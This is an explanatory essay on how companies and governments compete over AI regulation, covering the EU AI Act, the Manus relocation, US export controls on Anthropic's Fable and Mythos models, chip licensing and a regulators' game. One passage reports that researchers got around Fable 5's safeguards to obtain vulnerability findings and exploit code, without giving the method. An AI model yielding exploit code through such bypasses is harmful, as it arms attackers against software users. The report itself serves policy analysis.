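A company's option to leave a country affects whether it follows the rules there in the first place. Suppose a rule costs a company €30 million a year to follow in any country, and the company earns €200 million a year in a large country and €20 million in a small one. The large country can enforce the rule without losing the company, because the company would rather comply than leave. The company would leave the small country, because complying costs more than it earns there. If the small country's government thinks losing the product would be worse than the violation, it will tolerate the violation. The company can foresee this and never comply. Because governments cannot easily check a company's figures, a company that earns €200 million has a reason to talk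 as if it earned €20 million.

Lancieri and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off in *AI regulation* that arises when many countries regulate. If each country leaves foreign conduct alone, companies can exploit the differences between laws, but if each applies its own rules to everything its people use, companies must build separate products, which is expensive. Countries with similar interests may harmonize their rules to avoid both problems, though Lancieri and colleagues expect this to happen only selectively. They also suggest that President Trump's order of January 2025 might encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. This is hard to test on frontier developers because most of them were already there.

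### Why a new address changes little

The EU's AI Act gives companies little reason to relocate. Article 2 covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU.

According to Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the rule on output is meant to stop companies from getting around the law. The recital gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign contractor to run a high-risk system on data from Europe and send back the results. The Act applies even though the contractor never sells the system in Europe. The recital limits this to output that the foreign company intends for use in the EU, so a Brazilian lender would not be covered just because one of its customers later moved to Lisbon.

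If a Munich company that makes hiring software moved to Dubai but kept its German customers, it would keep its duties under the EU AI Act and would also have to appoint a representative in the EU. If it sold only to employers in the Gulf, the Act's duties on sellers would not have applied to it even when it was in Munich.

A company can ignore a foreign regulator's fines, as Clearview did, only if it does not need that regulator's market. This would not work well for frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have paying customers and staff in Europe, where the AI Office can have a model taken off the market.

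### Avoiding duties without moving

Companies may find it easier to redesign a product or reorganise a business than to relocate. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study what legal scholars call "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They describe the motive as financial, citing estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17 percent.

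Some of the gaps Yew and colleagues describe concern the scope of the EU AI Act. A company could run its AI abroad, have a person there make the final decision about a European, and then argue that the European received a human decision, not AI output. People tend to defer to a machine's advice, so the European might be no better protected than if the AI had decided. Recital 22 weakens the company's argument, but Yew and colleagues think the company could still make it.

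The Act's exemptions for research and open-source software also leave gaps. A company could label commercial development as research, or release a model as "open" while withholding what others would need to use it. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a scientific exemption from international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

A company can also try to get its product into a category with lighter duties. A product for grading students would probably be high-risk, but a general-purpose model that happens to be good at grading might not be. The company could sell schools much the same technology under a different description.

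Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new, so much of their evidence comes from other laws. Courts may also reject the arguments these strategies depend on. When people in Illinois sued Google under the state's biometric privacy law, Google argued that the law did not apply because it processed the photographs on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

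For frontier models, the most important gap is training location. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues call it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. If it does not, Japan's copyright exception is more useful to developers that sell in Europe.

### Shopping among sandboxes

A European start-up might also choose among regulators without leaving the EU. The AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before selling them. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and about 70 percent of EU countries had one by 2024.

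Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national regulators may interpret the Act differently and that companies could respond with "sandbox arbitrage". A company with a borderline product would apply to the sandbox in the country with the most generous interpretation, then sell in all 27 EU countries. Some governments have a reason to be generous because they hope an early sandbox will attract new AI businesses. Ahern cites evidence that venture investment is higher where there are financial sandboxes, though investors may favour those countries because they already supported the industry.

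A company has fewer reasons to choose a country for its AI sandbox than for its financial one. Regulators cannot relax the AI Act's rules inside an AI sandbox, and a company that completes the tests gets no presumption that its product complies. The company may also worry about showing its secrets to officials. The main benefit is that a participant who follows the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, which would matter to a small company with an unusual product.

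The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, so frontier developers cannot choose a lenient national regulator as they could under the GDPR. Shopping for a lenient national sandbox is therefore mostly a concern for high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

### Manus

The clearest case of an AI company that moved is Manus, which makes agents that do tasks such as coding and market research. Xiao Hong founded the company in China in 2022 (Caixin, *新加坡谈Manus*, 2026). It doesn't build its own models and runs its agents on Western ones (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). When it released its agent in March 2025, Chinese state media celebrated Manus as the country's next DeepSeek.

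The US Treasury was investigating an investment in Manus by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Caixin reports that Manus moved its core team to Singapore and closed its operating business in China in July 2025 to get around the investigation. Crellin adds that the move let it avoid Chinese rules on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Manus was thus escaping US and Chinese controls on investment and technology, and neither account gives AI safety rules as a reason.

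At first the move worked. By December 2025 Manus was earning $100 million a year in recurring revenue, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion, saying there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership".

China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would examine the deal, according to Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). On 27 April the country's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo it, in a single sentence that gave no reasons.

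O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains the likely legal basis for the order. Rules from 2021 let the agency review foreign investments that may affect national security, including unreported ones. China had never used these rules to reverse a completed deal before. Export controls would not have allowed officials to undo the purchase, and a competition case would have required a long review and published reasons. The order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which O'Melveny takes as a sign that Beijing was focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than its Singaporean registration.

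A day after the order, the research firm Trivium China (2026) wrote that it was unclear how Beijing claimed jurisdiction or what it could do if the companies refused, but they did not refuse. Beijing did not need a strong legal claim in Singapore, because Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters, and people who built a company in China may have relatives and property there. In March there had been a rumour that China had barred Manus executives from leaving the country, though a foreign ministry spokesperson denied knowing anything about it.

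The separation took months. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data and operations, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). Early investors including the Chinese technology company Tencent planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus, which its original founders still run, announced that it would be independent again and would delete some users' data, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*.

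Manus has done well since. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that its parent company raised more than US$500 million in October from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent. Manus's annualized revenue had reportedly reached about $500 million by June, five times its level when Meta bought the company. Manus has considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong share listing in 2027 or later. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) says it also plans to hire both in China and abroad.

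The founders therefore did not lose a fortune by moving, but they did not gain the freedom to sell to an American buyer, which Singapore could not give them. In July Chee Hong Tat, Singapore's national development minister, said that nobody had broken Singaporean law and that Singapore does not decide whether a technology company may leave its home country. This seriously limits Singapore's appeal as neutral ground for Chinese companies.

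Beijing has since made such moves harder. Rules that took effect on 1 July require companies to get approval to transfer export-controlled technology and related data abroad (Cheng, 2026, *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*). In November the office that had blocked the Manus deal stopped the Japanese company SoftBank from buying ABB's robotics business in China (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China*). This was a more ordinary use of the power than the Manus block, because the business was still in China.

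### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

In June 2026, after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, Austria suggested bringing the company to Europe. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, proposing that they explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in the EU. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reports that he offered legal certainty, capital, access to the European market and values that would suit Anthropic.

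Pröll's letter presents Europe's laws as a reason for an AI company to come, although regulation is usually said to drive companies away. "This company would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. He had a point about procedure, since the AI Office must give a company a chance to respond before fining it, whereas a government order had just cut Anthropic off from its foreign customers. But legal certainty also requires stable deadlines, and the EU was about to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems at the last minute.

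Pröll admitted that people would doubt the plan was possible, and he did not explain how it would work. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) points out that he could have meant a subsidiary, an equity stake or an arrangement for storing data. A subsidiary in Vienna could sell Anthropic's models only as long as Washington let the parent company supply them. To put the models beyond American control, Anthropic itself would have to move, along with its trained models.

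The US government could probably stop a frontier AI company from moving abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the president could use export controls and an emergency powers law to block the transfer of money, equipment and model weights without a vote in Congress. The argument is persuasive because a company cannot move abroad without dealing with foreigners, and the emergency law covers those dealings even if every chip stays in America.

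Anthropic would also have trouble paying for the move. When a similar proposal circulated in Germany in March, Daniel Abbou, the head of a German AI industry association, told the broadcaster DW that he would welcome Anthropic but thought the move unrealistic. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's main investors, and the company depends on American cloud computing and capital markets. Abbou feared that leaving would endanger its contracts and funding.

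Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that a frontier developer's engineers would be of little use abroad without computing power, most of which is in the United States. Leicht objects that people who discuss relocation imagine the developer as just a group of engineers who might prefer Paris to San Francisco. The Decoder doubts that Anthropic would want to leave, because it considers the company deeply patriotic and expects the Trump administration to retaliate if it left.

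The American restrictions might have done more to move researchers than Austria's invitation. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* notes that the restrictions also applied to foreign nationals working inside American labs, many of whom are crucial to developing the models. If the government had kept those people from their work for long, some would have had good reason to look for jobs abroad.

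### Threats and departures

Technology companies and their executives have warned several times that a law might drive them or their products out. The table compares some well-known warnings with what happened next.

| Year | Company and dispute | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Google, over censorship in China | It might close its Chinese site | It moved its search service to Hong Kong |
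| 2021 | Google, over payments to Australian publishers | It would withdraw its search engine | It stayed and made deals with publishers |
| 2022 | Meta, over data transfers from the EU | It might be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe | It stayed |
| 2023 | OpenAI, over the draft AI Act | It would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply | Within days it said it had no plans to leave |
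| 2023 | Meta, over payments to Canadian publishers | It would remove news from its platforms | It removed news in Canada but kept the platforms there |
| 2024 | OpenAI, over a California AI safety bill | Engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state | The governor vetoed the bill; a narrower law passed in 2025, and OpenAI stayed |

These cases fit the game well. Google had a minority share of the Chinese search market and faced demands that would have completely changed its product, so it left. Meta earned little from news and dropped it in Canada while keeping the rest of its business there. None of these companies left a market as valuable as the EU.

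Threats to leave may have influenced laws even when companies did not carry them out. Australia's government amended its law before passing it, and California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, though both were under pressure from many sides. A list of famous disputes also leaves out companies that quietly decided never to enter a market. But politicians who hear that a frontier developer will leave Europe have reason to doubt it, because the usual result has been a product that arrives late or not at all.

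### What moves and what stays

Sales offices and applied labs are the easiest operations to set up in a new country, and companies add them without closing the old ones, as OpenAI did when it chose Singapore for an applied lab. Companies put them where the customers are. Light rules may help attract them, but OpenAI also has offices in Paris and Munich, where the AI Act applies.

Start-ups move their legal base to another country fairly often. Manus did so within months, and many of the successful European start-ups in Draghi's report also moved, though not always as quickly. The European companies were founded before the AI Act, and many probably moved to follow investors and customers. European regulation in general may have contributed, but their departures do not show how much effect AI rules have.

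New data centres go where companies can get power, land and money, as in Abu Dhabi. A light AI law is a minor attraction, because a company has the same duties under the EU AI Act whether its model runs in Abu Dhabi or Frankfurt.

Frontier research teams have mostly stayed where they started. OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco despite California's frontier AI law, and Google DeepMind is still in London. Manus moved its core engineers, but it used other companies' models and so had no huge training runs to pay for or move.

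When the leading labs want to hire researchers abroad, they open another office. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose Zurich, where Google already employed many AI researchers and a strong technical university trains more. Switzerland's position outside the EU does little to explain the choice, because any model the Zurich teams help build must meet the AI Act's requirements before people in the EU can use it.

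## Does control of chips and models count for more than rules?

A company building a data centre anywhere will probably need American chips, and most of the leading models that run on them are American too. Some analysts conclude that control of supplies matters more than rules, because a government that controls something others need can attach conditions to it abroad, however strictly it regulates AI at home. The Carnegie Endowment takes this view when it urges democracies to form partnerships that would let them "collectively dominate the AI value chain", from raw materials to finished services.

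A country doesn't need light AI rules to have power over chips or models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, where the AI Act applies, decides whether ASML may export those machines to China. The United States has far more of this power because Nvidia, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all American. But the power lasts only while customers have no good substitute, and models are much easier to replace than chips.

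### How a chip licence reaches a foreign data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can still need a licence from the US Commerce Department, because its makers used American technology. The department can refuse or delay the licence, or set conditions that can affect how a data centre operates in a place where American law would otherwise have little force.

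G42's partnership with Microsoft is the fullest example, as Chavez (2025) explains in *U.S. AI Statecraft*. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company and took a seat on its board. With input from the US and Emirati governments, the two companies signed an agreement requiring G42 to check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of an Emirati court. Although the agreement did not require it, G42 also removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. That September the US government approved advanced chips for a facility that Microsoft runs inside a G42 data centre.

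The agreement's conditions are meant to keep American technology away from China, and they don't help an Emirati who is treated unfairly by hiring software.

The terms for the much larger Abu Dhabi campus took longer to settle. Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American companies operating there. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, and to require logs, audits and American inspections. In October 2025, five months after the two presidents attended the unveiling of the campus, the Commerce Department had still not authorised the chip exports.

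A month later, Washington let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). That was about a third of what G42 had hoped to receive each year. At the roughly 3 kilowatts per chip allowed for in Humain's latest Nvidia deal, 35,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts, little more than half the capacity of the first two buildings on the campus. A host can therefore finish its buildings on time and still have to wait for Washington to approve the chips needed to fill them.

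The United States relaxed these controls on 10 July 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE government and approved companies no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. The approved companies include G42 and its cloud business Core42, as well as Amazon, Apple and xAI. Freifeld linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The same notice made it easier to export military equipment and satellites, so the UAE may owe the concession more to its usefulness in a war than to its data centres. The Commerce Department wrote the list of approved companies and could presumably remove a company from it.

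American influence can continue after the chips arrive, because American companies run many foreign data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total value, and 56 percent of the value of projects with a reported AI use. Governments can claim authority over their own companies abroad, so a country that builds a data centre to gain independence may find that the operator has to obey American orders.

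These estimates are rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power. They could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment, so the American share could be considerably higher.

### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

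The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks said that the method gave users a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a government request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone,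 including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, starting immediately. It had sent such letters fairly often to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China, according to Just Security. This letter was the first known use of export controls on access to an AI model.

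The legal basis was doubtful. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the letter also covered Danes and Canadians.

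The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself had often complained that Chinese developers did this. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it. A legal technology company sued over the directive on 23 June.

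The doubts had no effect that evening because Anthropic obeyed within hours. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos for more than 100 American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

### What Washington gained

Although the US has no federal AI law, its government made a frontier model unavailable worldwide in one evening. The EU's AI Office must let a company respond before issuing an order, and its orders apply only in Europe.

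Washington also got a change in the product. Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. An American letter thus made Fable more cautious for programmers in Lyon too, while worldwide changes of this kind are hard to trace to the AI Act.

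Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for government research. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, made clear that the method could be used again, telling a House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the early-access process, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not needed to approve the letter. Members of both parties were uneasy, and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

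The safety benefit is less clear. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have switched to Kimi the next day. A similar letter to Kimi's developer, Moonshot, would have had no effect.

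### What it cost

Responding on Sunday 14 June, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that models like these raised serious security concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission was also looking at the consequences for European users. It had no obvious way to get the models back, since European law can set conditions on products sold in Europe but cannot make the American government allow their export.

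Other politicians were blunter. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Singapore and Britain. The same alarm led to Austria's invitation to Anthropic. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects many of these reactions.

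This alarm did not change EU policy. The EU's main plan for reducing its dependence, a package on chips, cloud computing and AI with a target of €422 billion in investment, came out on 3 June, nine days before the directive. The Commission had not settled how to finance it, and only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The directive gave supporters a much better argument for the package but did not resolve how to pay for it.

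Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. This seems right, and it explains why a government might accept that trade-off. The gain came within three weeks, while building a European substitute for Anthropic would take years and might fail.

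### The threat to tax foreign data centres

The Gulf states also received a warning on 20 November, when President Trump told a White House news conference that American companies could build data centres in other countries, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". He added that he had not yet told his officials. He gave no rate, starting date or list of companies (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). The only project he named was in Finland. He said that China would otherwise "take all of them", which is puzzling because the July rule had just made it easier for Amazon and xAI to equip data centres in the UAE.

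The threat had not become policy by 26 November, when *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) still treated it as a threat. Only Congress can create a new tax, so Trump would need either a new law or an existing power with a similar effect.

Even so, the threat matters to companies choosing sites for buildings they will use for decades. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) values the region's planned data centres at $153 billion. In the earlier invented example, a developer gained $6 billion by building in Abu Dhabi two years sooner than elsewhere. If it now sees a one-in-four chance of a $10 billion tax, the expected cost is $2.5 billion. It would still build there but offer the host much less in return.

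The effect would depend on how Congress wrote the tax. G42 is funding and building the Abu Dhabi campus, so a tax on American companies that build abroad might exempt it but apply to Amazon's own sites in Saudi Arabia. In that case Gulf companies could gain, because American companies would rent from them instead of building. A tax on American companies that use foreign data centres would be far worse for the UAE, since American companies were to receive about four-fifths of its chips.

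But politics inside the United States is pushing companies to look abroad. A Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* argues that this resistance is leading technology companies to consider the Gulf. Trump wants towns to accept data centres and demand payment for them. The day before his threat, the Senate approved a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). If the bill becomes law and works, it could hurt the Gulf's position more than the tax would, because the Gulf's main advantage is speed.

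### What a host can do once the data centre is running

A government that hosts a data center controls the electricity, the land and the police, so in theory it could demand data under local law, raise its prices or shut the center down. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that if much of America's AI industry comes to depend on foreign sites, host states may gain "structural leverage" to use in a diplomatic dispute. Brookings raises this as a question for later papers and has not yet measured the risk.

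A host country's leverage over an AI developer probably depends on what the data centre does. A developer can train a model almost anywhere, so it can move the next training run if it has spare computing power at home. Answering users' questions works better close to those users, so a host that shut down such a service would mostly hurt its own region, including its ministries and banks. A host would have the most leverage over a developer that had put much of its training capacity there and could not replace it for years.

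Brookings compares this danger with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doubts that data centres will ever be as concentrated. The UAE is far from having Taiwan's position, since most of its campus is still unbuilt.

The host may also gain security, because Washington has more reason to defend the Gulf if valuable American equipment is there. Brookings lists new security commitments among the possible downsides for the United States. For a small state within range of Iranian drones, that protection could be worth more than rent. But such influence over American foreign policy doesn't give the UAE a say in how Anthropic or OpenAI designs a model.

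### Packages, alliances and open models

The United States uses its supply of AI technology to attract countries as well as to restrict them. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, including chips, cloud services, models and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can help finance the ones it selects. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended a similar approach, arguing that useful American applications would reduce other countries' desire for their own frontier computing.

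A complete package is convenient but makes the buyer more dependent. A country that buys only American chips can run a French or Chinese model on them, while one that buys the whole package could lose several parts of it in a single dispute. The June directive therefore made the export programme harder to sell.

Pax Silica, an American-led alliance, deals with the earlier stages of production. Its members cooperate on secure chip supplies and advanced manufacturing, explicitly to counter China. They include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. Nolan describes it as an attempt to tie allies to American AI infrastructure. Members with valuable factories may have some influence over the alliance, because Washington needs their cooperation too. A country's AI laws seem to matter little for membership, since South Korea has a general AI law and Britain has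 none.

In October 2026 China proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This is almost the reverse of the American directive, which cut off ordinary users. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports, so it would do little to slow the spread of Chinese models.

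Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and charge much less than foreign rivals for their best products, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. Widespread use helps them improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than any other country's (Hugging Face, 2026).

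Neither Alibaba nor Beijing can switch off a copy of Qwen that a company in Nairobi has already downloaded. China gains some technological influence when engineers build on its models. It can also stop releasing new versions, but that is a much weaker threat than the one Washington carried out in June.

### Are customers switching?

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can count chips and check their serial numbers, but they cannot do this with software. Customers can also replace some supplies far more easily than others.

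| Supply | Who can withhold it | When the customer feels it | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | The US government | At the next expansion or upgrade, since installed chips keep working | Chinese chips, which are less powerful |
| A closed model such as Fable | The US government or the developer | Within hours | Another company's model |
| Power and a site | The host government | At once | Data centres elsewhere, if they have room |
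| An open-weight model already downloaded | Nobody | Only when newer versions stop coming | None needed |

After the directive, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted in Fortune (2026) that companies and governments would explore alternatives from Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and Chinese open-source developers. OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models, provides evidence of switching. In August, Chinese models accounted for more than 60 percent of its traffic, while the American share had fallen from about 70 percent to 30 percent in a year, according to commentary in Fortune (2026).

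Most of this shift cannot be a response to the directive. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) reports that Chinese models had held at least 30 percent of business traffic on OpenRouter every week since early February, four months before the letter. They cost 60 to 90 percent less than American models, which is enough to explain their share. The Chinese share of American companies' traffic reached a record 58 percent by mid-July, compared with a peak of 46 percent reported about a week earlier. The directive may have contributed to that jump, but the two figures may also measure slightly different things.

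OpenRouter's figures also exaggerate what American companies have lost. They count tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and customers use more tokens when tokens are cheap. If Chinese models cost 80 percent less, a 60 percent share of tokens is only about 23 percent of spending. OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models.

Data on business spending show a much smaller change. Ramp handles expenses for many American companies. The share of its AI-buying customers that pay for platforms offering open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). The share grew by 0.2 percentage points in July, slightly less than the monthly average since January, so there was no visible rush after the directive. Econlab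 found in *Cracks in the AI thesis* that companies buying AI for the first time still choose American developers.

But Ramp's customers are a poor test group because American companies have little reason to fear an order aimed at foreigners, even though they lost Fable too. The spending data do not cover people in places such as Paris, Seoul and São Paulo, who have the most reason to switch. Some European governments had begun to leave American suppliers before June. The European Parliament replaced Google's search engine with Qwant, a French one, and Germany, France and the Netherlands moved some public services off Microsoft's systems.

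Switching is also harder at the frontier. In August, American developers still led on the hardest reasoning tasks. A foreign ministry can summarise its documents with an open-weight model on its own computers and lose very little, but if it wants the best available model for finding flaws in its own networks, it still has to buy from an American company and accept that the supply could stop suddenly.

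## Does competition between jurisdictions lower safety standards?

All three strategies treat AI rules partly as a way to win something from other countries. Some critics reject that idea altogether, arguing that when governments compete over rules for frontier AI, each ends up with less safety than it would have chosen alone. A stricter country cannot fully protect itself, because a model built under lax rules elsewhere can still harm its people.

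### Abiri's three premises

The law professor Abiri (2025) makes the fullest version of this case in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri sees this belief in Washington and, in a narrower form, in Beijing, which dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept the censorship and security assessments. Abiri argues that the belief also weakens international agreements. On Abiri's reading, the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at a 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, was to meet again.

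Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three premises all hold.

Abiri argues that a burst of speed doesn't produce a lasting lead, because AI spreads too fast. Developers publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know to their next job. On a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure. The gap was still only 2.7 percent in March 2026.

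A narrow lead could still be valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, a country three months ahead might use those months to extend its lead. Abiri's figures end in early 2025, so they cannot rule this out.

The second premise is that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri gives examples of regulation that saved time. Britain's sandbox for financial technology cut the average wait for authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that good procedures are faster than bad ones, but a ten-month review would still be very long for a frontier model. Some of Abiri's other evidence is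 weaker. The survey in which investors wanted clearer regulation was about digital assets, not AI. To show that China regulates too, Abiri points out that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval there, but this is the kind of delay that opponents of regulation fear.

Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The defensible claim is that a rule's design matters more than its existence.

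The third premise is that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even without safeguards. Abiri considers cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control. Abiri argues that if rivals can steal or copy a model within months, a country that rushes to build a dangerous one also arms those rivals. This is Abiri's best argument, and it is stronger if the first one is right. The faster AI spreads, the less a country gains from being first and the sooner its rivals have what it built.

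Abiri concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play." But Abiri's three replies do not settle what a country should do if it stops competing while another continues.

### A game between two regulators

Suppose two countries, A and B, share an AI industry worth $10 billion a year. If their rules are equally strict, each gets $5 billion. If only one is lax, it attracts $8 billion and leaves $2 billion for the other. A lax country also suffers $2 billion of harm at home, for example from fraud and unfair hiring. The table shows what A gets, then what B gets, in billions of dollars.

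| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **A is lax** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

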